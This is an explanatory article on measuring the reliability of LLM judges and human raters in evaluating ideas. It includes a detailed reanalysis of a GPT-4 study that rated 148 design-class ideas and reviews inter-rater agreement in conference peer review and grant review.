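# Can language models reliably rank AI-generated ideas when human raters disagree?

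## What does it mean to rate an idea reliably?

Idea evaluation means deciding which of many proposals deserve time and money. Companies evaluate suggestions for new products, funding bodies evaluate research proposals, and design students evaluate ideas from brainstorming sessions. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work. Researchers now also use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to evaluate ideas, which were often written by another language model.

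An LLM judge is a large language model used to score ideas or choose between them, and a rater is a person who does the same. Researchers usually evaluate an LLM judge by comparing it with a panel, a group of raters whose scores serve as the standard. They often treat the panel average, the mean of the raters' scores for each idea, as the right answer. But panel members tend to disagree about ideas, sometimes badly.

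### Why an idea has no answer key

Rating an idea takes judgment, because an idea can't be checked like a sum or tested like a program. One idea from a design class was a pillow that tracks its owner's posture and prompts them to take a break. Its worth depends on whether somebody already sells one and whether people want reminders from a pillow, and a rater can't look up the second because nobody has built it yet. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, explains that researchers use human judges when right-or-wrong scoring won't do and someone has to place the item on a scale. Full research ideas are even harder to rate, because a rater has to judge their method, feasibility and empirical promise all at once. For that reason, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for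 Scientific Novelty Assessment*, chose to study bare research questions instead.

Researchers usually make the task manageable by splitting "good" into criteria. A widely used framework by Dean and colleagues has four criteria, which are novelty, workability (also called feasibility), relevance to the problem, and specificity. Creativity researchers often use only two, novelty and usefulness. Researchers choose from these lists to suit the purpose of their study. In *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (Shaer, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, experts and novices all rated ideas from a design class. The study kept relevance and novelty, dropped workability and specificity as matters for a later stage of design, and added "insightfulness". Two studies of "idea quality" may therefore have measured rather different things.

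People use LLM judges mostly because there are too many ideas for humans to read. When a team needs one excellent idea rather than fifty decent ones, it makes sense to generate a great many and search for the best, and the search then takes most of the effort. Falk, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?*, started from 193,353 projects built at hackathons, short events where teams make prototypes. That was more than any panel could read. The researchers had language models score 21,318 of them and compared the models with human judges on 30. For research ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a vast literature that uses LLM judges, along with cruder measures such as counts of unusual word sequences, as stand-ins for expert assessment.

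### One idea at a time, or two

In pointwise judging, the judge sees a single idea and returns a score. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) describes the typical procedure: researchers give the model a scoring rubric, the idea and a set of related papers, and instruct it to identify the idea's main contributions, compare them with the papers and return a score. Sorting the scores produces a ranking. This takes only one model call per idea, but scoring a hundred ideas on a five-point scale will produce many ties. The method also relies on the judge applying the scale consistently from the first idea to the ninetieth.

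Pairwise judging avoids that second problem. The judge sees two ideas side by side and picks the better one, and the ideas are then ranked by their number of wins. This takes many comparisons, since a hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and the order in which the two ideas appear can affect the judge's choice. (In listwise judging, the judge sorts a whole list at once.) Some studies use more than one format. For instance, *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tests six models as novelty judges both ways.

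The format of the human ratings matters in a comparison too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) examined how researchers had used a popular set of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters had compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later researchers had LLM judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales from 1–3 to 1–100, and then correlated the results with the human scores despite these differences.

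### Noise and bias

Errors in judgment take two forms, noise and bias. Noise is variation between raters, or in one rater from day to day, that has nothing to do with the idea. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as a habit of scoring long descriptions above short ones. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare the two using teams at a shooting range. A noisy team's shots scatter across the whole target, while a biased team's shots cluster tightly off to one side, perhaps because the rifle's sight is bent.

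A researcher who collects several scores for each idea can measure how much the raters disagree without knowing which ideas are good. To measure how far the scores systematically differ from the ideas' real quality, the researcher needs some outside knowledge of that quality, which usually nobody has.

Averaging a panel's ratings partly cancels the raters' independent errors, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. A bias affects a ranking only if it favors some ideas over others. Adding a point to every idea leaves the order unchanged, but adding one only to well-written ideas can change it.

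### Four properties that get confused

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same idea the same score, or put two ideas in the same order. Self-consistency is the extent to which one rater or model repeats its verdict when it judges the same idea again. People are often poor at this. Kahneman and his co-authors cite software developers who estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, with estimates that differed by 71% on average. Raters can also be self-consistent without agreeing with each other. Tinsley and Weiss (1975) note in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* that three raters could each repeat their own ratings while disagreeing completely with one another.

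Reliability is a ratio. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the ideas, with noise making up the rest:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives an example with invented spine measurements. True differences between patients contribute 9.6 to the total variance and error contributes 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6/22.4, or 0.43.

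Because it is a ratio, reliability depends on the ideas as well as on whoever scores them. Give a careful panel thirty ideas of nearly equal merit and reliability will be low, since there is hardly any true variance to find. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how far this can go. A model marked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which in psychometrics means how well several items measure one thing. It came to 0.52 on the model's marks. It also came to 0.52 on marks with no errors in them at all. In simulation, with the model's error rate held at 4.72%, the same coefficient ran from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were. (Shaer and colleagues use "internal consistency" in another sense, for agreement among the ratings within one group, such as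 their three experts.)

Validity is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. A thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly repeatable but useless, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to LLM judges. It tests whether judges respond correctly to edits when deciding if a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should stay the same, while others changed how much was being claimed, so the verdict should change. Across seven models, with thresholds set to make them about equally stable, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the wording edits, which would have passed a test of consistency alone, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim.

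### Fifteen scores, many answers

Different measures of agreement can give very different numbers for the same set of ratings. In this made-up example, three raters score five ideas from 1 to 7.

| Idea | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.67 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.67 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of ideas to which two raters give the same score. Ana and Cleo match on three ideas out of five, or 60%, while Ana and Ben never match, so they get 0%. Another measure is how often two raters prefer the same idea in a pair. The five ideas make ten pairs, and Ana and Ben agree on all ten because each of Ben's scores is two points higher than Ana's. Ana and Cleo agree on seven, so Ana agrees more with Cleo by the first measure and more with Ben by the second.

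Raw percentages flatter people who would often agree by luck. Two raters who each reject 90% of ideas at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, subtracts that luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ana and Cleo each use the scores 1 to 5 once, so they would match 20% of the time by chance. They actually match 60% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50. Ana and Ben have a kappa of −0.14, worse than chance, even though they rank the ideas identically. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters, and it is 0.12 for the whole table. In their basic forms, both measures treat scores as unordered labels, so they count 4 versus 5 as the same amount of disagreement as 1 versus 7.

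Correlations, by contrast, ignore whether one rater scores consistently higher than another. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores. Both run from −1 to 1. On both measures, Ana's scores have a correlation of 1.0 with Ben's and 0.6 with Cleo's. The two measures differ when raters put the ideas in the same order but space their scores differently. If Ana had given idea A a 7, her Spearman correlation with Ben would stay at 1.0, but her Pearson correlation would fall to 0.96.

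The intraclass correlation estimates reliability itself, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the ideas. The "absolute agreement" form counts Ben's generosity as error and gives just under 0.50 for a single rater. The "consistency" form considers only the relative scores and gives 0.73. Both forms can also be calculated for the average of all three raters, which raises the figures to 0.75 and 0.89 respectively, because averaging cancels some of the noise. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of chatbot answers for surgical patients, averaging raised the figure for relevance scores from 0.154 for one rater to 0.353 for three.

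Koo and Li's rule of thumb is that an intraclass correlation below 0.5 is poor and one between 0.75 and 0.9 is good, so Ana, Ben and Cleo are a poor panel or a good one depending on which form of it a paper reports. Koo and Li also recommend using at least 30 varied items. The right form depends on how the scores will be used. If the aim is to rank five ideas that everyone has scored, Ben's two extra points don't affect the ranking. They do matter if every idea that scores 5 or more gets funded, because Ben would fund three ideas and Ana would fund one. They also matter when different raters see different proposals, because the proposals Ben scores get an advantage unrelated to their quality. In Tinsley and Weiss's table of three raters who order ten people identically but at different levels, the intraclass correlation is 1.00 if the differences in level are ignored and 0.18 if they count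 as error.

### When the standard itself is shaky

Suppose an LLM judge scores the same five ideas and ranks them A, B, C, D, E. Its ranking matches Ana's, Ben's and the panel average perfectly, but its agreement with Cleo is only 0.6. The judge could be excellent and Cleo careless, or Cleo may have given idea C a 1 because she alone knew that somebody had patented it years ago. The fifteen scores can't show which explanation is correct. If Cleo is right about C, the judge has repeated the panel's mistake and still agrees perfectly with the panel average.

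Unreliable human ratings make it difficult to test LLM judges against people. Chehbouni and her co-authors describe the standard argument that human ratings are a sound measure, so a judge that correlates with them must also be sound. They point to an older condition from research on automatic evaluation, that the human judgments must first be ones that "can be reliably elicited". When this condition fails, a judge's agreement with the raters can understate or overstate its quality. Noise in the ratings limits how closely even a perfect judge could match them. Chehbouni and her co-authors also cite work in which high uncertainty among the human raters made a judge's correlation with them look better than it should.

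In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), fifty paid participants with graduate-level training in computing compared ten pairs of AI-generated research reports, with five people judging each pair. Any two participants who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The LLM judge agreed with individual participants 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The paper interprets this as evidence that the judge follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. That may be true, but with only ten pairs, the uncertainty range for the 68% is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' own 58%. These figures could come from a judge that recognizes good research, with its measured agreement limited by noise in the participants' judgments, or from one that favors polished reports, if most participants favored them too.

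## What happened when GPT-4, experts and novices rated the same 148 ideas?

The posture pillow from the last section came from an undergraduate course on tangible interaction design, the design of computer interfaces that people handle physically. In February 2023, Shaer and colleagues ran a 70-minute idea session with 16 students in that course, then had experts, novices and GPT-4 rate all the resulting ideas. The study was an early test of an LLM judge on ideas that a language model had partly written, and its results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

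### Where the ideas and the scores came from

The students worked in five teams to design a device for people who work or study on the move. They used brainwriting, in which everyone writes ideas down separately before the group discusses them. Each team then asked GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, for more ideas and built on its suggestions. The students wrote 97 ideas by themselves, GPT-3 wrote 29, and the two together produced 22. Most were about a sentence long. Each team picked one idea for a semester-long project.

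The experts were researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI). The novices were six students who had finished an HCI course but weren't in this class. Both groups saw the ideas in random order, without seeing who or what had written them, and scored each from 1 to 5 on relevance to the brief, innovation and insightfulness. In June 2023, the study team gave GPT-4 the same definitions and ran it 30 times, each in a fresh session. Of these runs, 29 finished.

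GPT-4 also helped write the scale. Three HCI researchers tested a first draft and discussed their disagreements. The team then asked GPT-4 to score some sample ideas and explain its scores, and added words from those explanations to the definitions, repeating the process about three times. Because the human raters used this scale, its wording may have moved their scores closer to GPT-4's, but the study had no second scale for comparison.

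### How far each group agreed within itself

Across its 29 runs, GPT-4 had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 for relevance, 0.40 for innovation and 0.49 for insightfulness. Shaer and colleagues call this consistency "moderate" in one place and "robust" in another. Kappa is a harsh measure here because it counts ratings that are close but not identical as disagreements.

The paper describes the experts and novices as having "medium to low internal consistency", but neither the published version nor the preprint gives a kappa for either group. The paper then reports a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether scores follow a bell curve and doesn't measure agreement.

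The paper's standard deviations (a measure of how widely an idea's scores spread around their average) for the five project ideas give a rough idea of the difference. Averaged over the five ideas and three criteria, the standard deviation was 1.13 for the experts, 0.77 for the novices and 0.45 for GPT-4. So GPT-4 was probably the most consistent of the three, at least on those ideas. However, this compares GPT-4's consistency with itself to agreement between different experts. A fair comparison would need an expert to score the same ideas again on another day, or several different models to score them as a panel.

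Some of the experts' individual scores can be worked out from the published figures. For innovation, Team 3's portable desk for commuters had an expert average of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 2.08. The only three whole-number scores that give those figures are 1, 4 and 5. For relevance, Team 5's sleep mask had an average of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 1.83, which fits the scores 1, 2, 4 and 5.

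That makes four scores for the mask, although Shaer and colleagues write that they report only the three experts who rated every idea. They recruited a fourth, who rated only some. Three whole-number scores always average to a whole number or a number ending in .33 or .67. The experts' averages for the projects of Teams 1, 2 and 5 include 3.75, 4.25 and 2.25, which require four scores. The averages for Teams 3 and 4 are consistent with three.

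The experts' top four ideas had total scores of 13, 12.5, 12.5 and 12.5, and their bottom four had 5.75, 5.33, 5.25 and 5.25. By the same arithmetic, three raters' scores can't average 12.5, 5.75 or 5.25. The averages seem to include the fourth expert's scores wherever they existed. If that expert was harsher or kinder than the others, the ideas they rated moved down or up the list for reasons unrelated to quality.

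### How closely the rankings matched

GPT-4 was generous. It averaged 4.19 for relevance, 3.72 for innovation and 3.68 for insightfulness, against 3.57, 2.79 and 3.01 from the experts and 3.38, 3.11 and 3.13 from the novices. It gave the lowest score, 1, to only one idea, on one criterion. (The students were more generous still about their own work, averaging 4.75 for relevance and 4.45 for each of the other two.)

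To rank the ideas, Shaer and colleagues averaged each group's scores on each criterion and added up the three averages, so an idea could get anything from 3 to 15. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of groups:

| Groups compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Experts and GPT-4 | 0.556 |
| Novices and GPT-4 | 0.547 |
| Experts and novices | 0.602 |

They conclude that GPT-4's ranking is "generally in agreement" with both human rankings. On these figures, GPT-4 matched the experts nearly as well as the novices did. With 148 ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.66 for GPT-4's correlation with the experts and from 0.49 to 0.70 for the novices', so the study doesn't establish which of them followed the experts more closely. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because averaging its 29 runs removes nearly all of the run-to-run noise, while averaging six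 novices still leaves a fair amount of noise in their ratings. Disagreement among the experts lowers both correlations, but the size of this effect can't be calculated without knowing the panel's reliability.

Newer models haven't clearly done better. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, mostly small and cheap, with the average of three trained raters on 1,103 ideas written by people. The individual models' ratings correlated with the human average at 0.41 to 0.52, and the models' combined average correlated at 0.50. The ideas and criteria differed from those in the GPT-4 study, so the comparison is loose.

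A correlation measures agreement across the whole list, but a team choosing a project cares mostly about the highest- and lowest-ranked ideas. GPT-4 ranked one of the experts' top four ideas second. It placed the other three in its top half, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the top half holds 74 ideas, and three ideas placed at random would all land there about one time in eight. Two of the experts' top four were also among the novices' top ideas.

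GPT-4 did better at identifying the worst ideas. Three of the experts' bottom four were among GPT-4's lowest six, which would happen by chance about once in 6,700 tries. The fourth was in the middle of GPT-4's list. So GPT-4's ratings evidently reflected something that the experts also saw in the worst ideas. The novices placed all four in their lowest quarter, though none at the very bottom.

### Could the teams have thrown out GPT-4's low-rated ideas?

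Shaer and colleagues conclude that if GPT-4 had given feedback during the session, the teams "could have safely discarded" the ideas it rated low. Their reasons are that none of those ideas became a project, and that none of the ideas the experts rated low got a high rating from GPT-4.

The first reason rests on five ideas, one for each team. If GPT-4 had scored ideas at random and the teams had thrown out the lowest quarter, all five projects would still have survived nearly one time in four. A filter that loses none of five good ideas could still lose as many as 45% of good ideas in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. The paper also doesn't define "rated low", so it isn't clear how many ideas the teams would have thrown out.

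The projects also differ from the ideas a filter would have scored, because four of the five combined earlier ideas. Team 1 merged a student's idea for a platform that rates places to work with GPT-3's idea for an interactive public display. Team 3's desk wasn't in the original pool and appeared only in the project proposal, which combined a student's "portable desk that is stable on bumpy rides" with GPT-3's suggestion to build in a wireless router. A filter used during the session would have scored the component ideas separately, and a high score for the combination doesn't show that each would have passed. The paper gives no separate scores for them.

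A team's choice also doesn't prove that an idea is good or that the ones it passed over are bad, because the teams were made up of novice designers who had given their own ideas the top mark 60% of the time.

The second reason runs into trouble with Team 5's project, a sleep mask that changes temperature over the course of a journey and vibrates to wake the wearer before their stop. For innovation, the experts gave it an average of 2.00 and GPT-4 gave it 4.93. The experts' average and standard deviation imply scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, so none of them went above the middle of the scale, while GPT-4 must have given it a 5 in almost every run. Shaer and colleagues do point this out as the largest disagreement over any of the chosen ideas. Adding up the three criteria for all five projects shows how far it goes:

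| Project | Experts | Novices | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, map of places to work | 9.75 | 10.00 | 12.44 |
| Team 2, posture pillow | 10.75 | 10.83 | 12.90 |
| Team 3, commuter desk | 11.00 | 11.17 | 11.97 |
| Team 4, paired stress toy | 10.33 | 10.33 | 12.47 |
| Team 5, sleep mask | 7.25 | 10.33 | 13.83 |
| Average over all ideas | 9.37 | 9.62 | 11.59 |

The experts rated the mask lowest of the five projects, more than two points below their average idea, while GPT-4 rated it highest, more than two points above its own average. The experts rated the desk highest and GPT-4 rated it lowest. The rank correlation between the experts and GPT-4 on these five ideas is −0.6. Five ideas are far too few to trust that number, but it raises the possibility that much of the overall correlation of 0.556 came from agreement on the obviously poor ideas, with little agreement on the decent ones.

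If "rated low" means clearly below average, the mask is a counterexample to the claim. One could defend the claim by limiting "rated low" to the experts' bottom four ideas, which all scored well below the mask's 7.25. The claim would then cover only those four, one of which GPT-4 placed in the middle of its list.

The two reasons also conflict over the mask. The first treats a team's choice as the sign of a good idea, so GPT-4 was right about the mask and the experts nearly rejected an idea that became a project. The second treats the experts' ratings as the standard, which makes GPT-4 badly wrong. The novices were closer to GPT-4 on innovation, giving the mask an average of 3.83, tied for their highest score for any project. The experts may have known of similar products, or they may have been too hard on a playful idea. The ratings don't show which, and Shaer and colleagues don't report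 how well the finished projects turned out.

To judge whether it is safe to discard the ideas GPT-4 ranked lowest, we need to know how many of them the experts thought were good. The paper mostly reports how GPT-4 ranked the experts' highest- and lowest-rated ideas instead. Those ranks imply that at least three of GPT-4's lowest six ideas were among the experts' lowest four, which is encouraging but limited evidence. A team shortening a list of 148 would probably discard thirty or forty ideas, and the paper doesn't report how the experts rated GPT-4's lowest thirty or forty.

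Two other accounts by members of the team are more cautious. *Toward Enhancing Ideation through Collaborative Group-AI Brainwriting*, a short workshop paper on the same project (Shaer, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), repeats that GPT-4 wouldn't have filtered out any of the chosen ideas but omits the line about safely discarding ideas. It presents the tool as an additional perspective for a team and doesn't propose automating the selection. *Harnessing AI for Creative Collaboration*, a blog post by co-author Mokryn, says that GPT-4's alignment with the experts "wasn't perfect".

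### What the authors concluded about noise and bias

Shaer and colleagues distinguish between noise and bias in GPT-4's ratings. They argue that its noise was low because it gave consistent scores over 29 runs. Its average scores differed from the experts', which they call a statistical bias, and they warn that a future system built this way could give teams harmfully biased feedback.

The first half is reasonable if noise means variation between one rater's repeated scores. As for bias, GPT-4's totals were on average 2.22 points above the experts', but the gap ranged from 0.97 points for the desk to 6.58 for the mask, which is enough variation to reorder a list. Each of GPT-4's averages comes from 29 runs, so more runs would hardly change them. The experts' scores are much less certain because they come from only three or four people, who disagreed about whether the mask was even relevant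 to the brief.

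## How much do people disagree about ideas, and why?

In the design class, one expert gave the sleep mask a 1 for relevance and another gave it a 5. Disagreements like this are common, and they persist even when the raters are better qualified or the proposals are longer. How much people disagree depends heavily on what they are rating and how similar the candidates are.

### Agreement as evidence of creativity

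When there is no answer key, creativity researchers have a standard method called the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed in *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982). She defined a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. A researcher asks a group of people to make the same sort of thing, such as a collage or a short poem, and gives the results to several experts. The experts work alone, see the products in random order and rate them relative to one another, using their own sense of what "creative" means. If their ratings agree, each product's average rating becomes its creativity score.

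The experts have to judge alone, since people who talk first may agree only because one of them was persuasive. Agreement among people who haven't talked suggests that they are all responding to something in the work, but they may just be using the same shortcut. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. Their decisions would be consistent but not correct. Amabile avoids this problem by defining creativity as whatever experts recognize as creative, which is easier to accept for a poem than for a product that has to sell.

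Experts are also expensive, so researchers have tried using novices. James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues tested this in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), where 10 experts and 106 novices rated 205 poems. The novices agreed with each other less than the experts did, and the correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.22. When members of the same team repeated the comparison with short stories, the correlation was 0.71. In 2013 they tried "quasi-experts", people with some training but no standing in the field. These raters did well enough on short stories, but results were mixed when people with some engineering background judged mousetrap designs.

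Whether novices can replace experts depends on the material. The novices in the design class had finished a relevant course, which made them closer to quasi-experts. Their correlation with the experts was 0.60, between the results for poems and stories. Recruiting more novices would make their average more stable but wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to the experts'.

### Two committees, the same papers

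NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its reviewing by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as program chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers didn't know that a second committee was reading the same paper.

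| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but a new set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figure of 23% is arguably a little low, because 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews count as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%. But many of the papers were borderline. If a rejection that "could be bumped up" counts as agreeing with an ordinary acceptance, and an acceptance that could be bumped down counts as agreeing with a rejection, the 23% drops to 16%.

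The two committees agreed least about the top papers. One committee picked 29 papers for the conference's more prestigious presentation slots and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a problem for anyone using a panel to find the single best idea in a large pool.

Cortes and Lawrence also used about 6,000 review scores from 2014 to estimate where the differences came from. Their model splits each score into three parts:

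score = shared quality of the paper + reviewer's general generosity + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The paper quality that reviewers agreed on had a variance of 1.28, reviewers' general tendency to score high or low had a variance of 0.24, and each reviewer's personal opinion of a particular paper had a variance of 1.27. The tendency to score high or low therefore explains only about 9% of the variation, and the rest is split almost equally between shared quality and personal opinion.

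Reviewers may have disagreed more than this model implies. The model should predict a correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two committees, but the observed correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence note that the model predicts 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, which is close to 0.55, but that formula is for two single reviewers. Averaging three reviewers cuts the variance of personal opinion to a third, which raises the prediction to 0.75. Their simulation also predicts more agreement than they observed. In the simulation, one committee would accept 63% of the other's choices, compared with about half in reality, although with so few accepted papers that gap could be chance. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so some of what looks like agreement about quality is really persuasion.

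In 24 cases in 2021, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. In a survey reported by Beygelzimer and colleagues, even co-authors who had submitted several papers together disagreed about a third of the time on which was better.

These were finished papers with results that reviewers could check. Bare ideas may be harder to judge. In a Stanford study of research ideas, reviewers agreed less than NeurIPS reviewers did on the same measure.

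### Grant proposals

A grant proposal is closer to an idea than a finished paper is, because it describes work that nobody has done yet. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality, in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

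Discussion led reviewers on the same panel to agree more, but it didn't bring different panels into agreement. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports earlier results from the same group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Before discussion, alpha for individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. A researcher who saw only one of these panels would have thought its scores fairly reliable.

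The applications in Pier and colleagues' 2018 study had all won funding, some right away and others after revision, according to UW–Madison, where the team worked. Such a narrow range of quality lowers reliability however competent the reviewers are. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a teaching tool that demonstrates this with grant reviews. Reliability that is adequate over the full range of proposals will often come out at zero for a narrow band of them. The 2018 result is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to separate excellent proposals from good ones, but it doesn't show whether they can spot bad ones.

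Agreement in earlier studies varies for the same reason. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites a summary of seven studies in which intraclass correlations for several raters together ranged from 0.00 to 0.50. Several of those studies covered only a restricted range of applications, such as the top 18%. Analyses of the full range gave higher figures.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) recruited 412 scientists to review 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal got about 26 reviews, many more than in the previous study. All the proposals were eventually funded, but half had failed on their first submission. For overall impact, the score that counts most, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. This implies that one reviewer's score has a reliability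 of about 0.08.

Reviewers in ordinary funding rounds agree a little more than that. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. Other estimates are similar. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) puts the usual correlation between two grant reviewers at 0.2 to 0.4. A review of 48 studies of academic journals, cited in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014), found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34.

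One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement among experts scoring proposals for a European Union research program and suggests that the proposals' high quality may be part of the reason. If so, the agreement may be less impressive than it sounds, because reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will seldom differ by much. For example, at one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers differed least from one another in points, yet their scores had the lowest reliability of the four because the applications' scores were so close together.

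Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists' scores were about 15% further apart than those of general panel members, although they had predicted that specialists would disagree less. Specialists may notice more things worth arguing about, or funders may send them the most difficult applications.

Reviewers seem to agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether the poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Scores differed more for the poorer applications, but two reviewers can disagree widely about how bad a proposal is and still both put it below the funding line. This could be useful for an LLM judge that only has to discard weak ideas, since human verdicts are more consistent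 for those than for the best ones.

### Novelty and usefulness at hackathons

People may disagree more on some criteria than on others. Falk and colleagues asked two experienced hackathon judges to score 30 projects from 1 to 5 for novelty and usefulness. When the researchers grouped the scores into 1–3 and 4–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.18 for novelty and 0.53 for usefulness. On the full five-point scale, kappa was 0.04 for novelty and 0.12 for usefulness.

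Part of the drop occurs because kappa penalizes near misses heavily. The gap between novelty and usefulness makes sense, because a rater has to know what else exists to judge novelty. But with only 30 projects, each of the two-group kappas could be off by about 0.3 in either direction, and two people are too few to show much about raters in general. In a comparison with four small language models, one of the raters reached a kappa of 0.42 with Llama 3.1, while two of the models reached 0.59 with each other on novelty.

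### Rating the same idea twice

These comparisons are all between different people, but a study at Duke University tested whether researchers agreed with themselves. In each of two surveys, 63 researchers from six departments rated seven research ideas close to their own field. A language model wrote six of the ideas, and the seventh, the control, came from a published paper by someone else. Each participant saw the same control in both surveys. Participants gave every idea nine scores, including one for overall quality from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

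On average, the control ideas scored 0.44 points higher the second time. This rise isn't certain, because it ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 under different rules for removing outliers and was statistically significant under only some of them. The evidence that individuals changed their minds is stronger. Test-retest reliability (the intraclass correlation between a person's first and second scores for the same idea) was between 0.59 and 0.74 for overall quality. These figures slightly overstate how consistently people judged the ideas. Participants had different control ideas, so a person who always scores generously raises the correlation just as a clearly good idea does. People's values seemed steadier than their scores, since the weight they placed on criteria such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

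The Duke team also tested whether an AI system would produce better ideas after learning from human ratings. They adjusted an LLM judge to match the first-wave ratings of 41 faculty members, then used it to select new ideas for the second survey. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, while scores for the unchanged control ideas rose by 0.44. After the team subtracted each participant's change on the control idea, the difference between new and old ideas was −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

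That interval is still consistent with a real improvement of almost half a point, and the correction depends on a single repeated idea per person. When a separate group of 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, their scores rose by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. If people's standards drifted by that little, some of the gain would remain after the correction. Still, without the control idea, the team could not have told whether the system had improved or the raters had become more generous.

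### Five reasons to disagree

Raters can disagree about an idea because they make careless mistakes, lack relevant knowledge, predict different outcomes, hold different values or use the rating scale differently. No study has measured all five causes together, but several suggest roughly how large their effects are.

Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend decisions, about the 2021 papers on which the two committees had split. In 48% of responses, the chair considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. The 7% may be low partly because chairs were reluctant to admit a mistake. The responses covered only 99 of the 203 split papers, and chairs from both committees replied for only 18.

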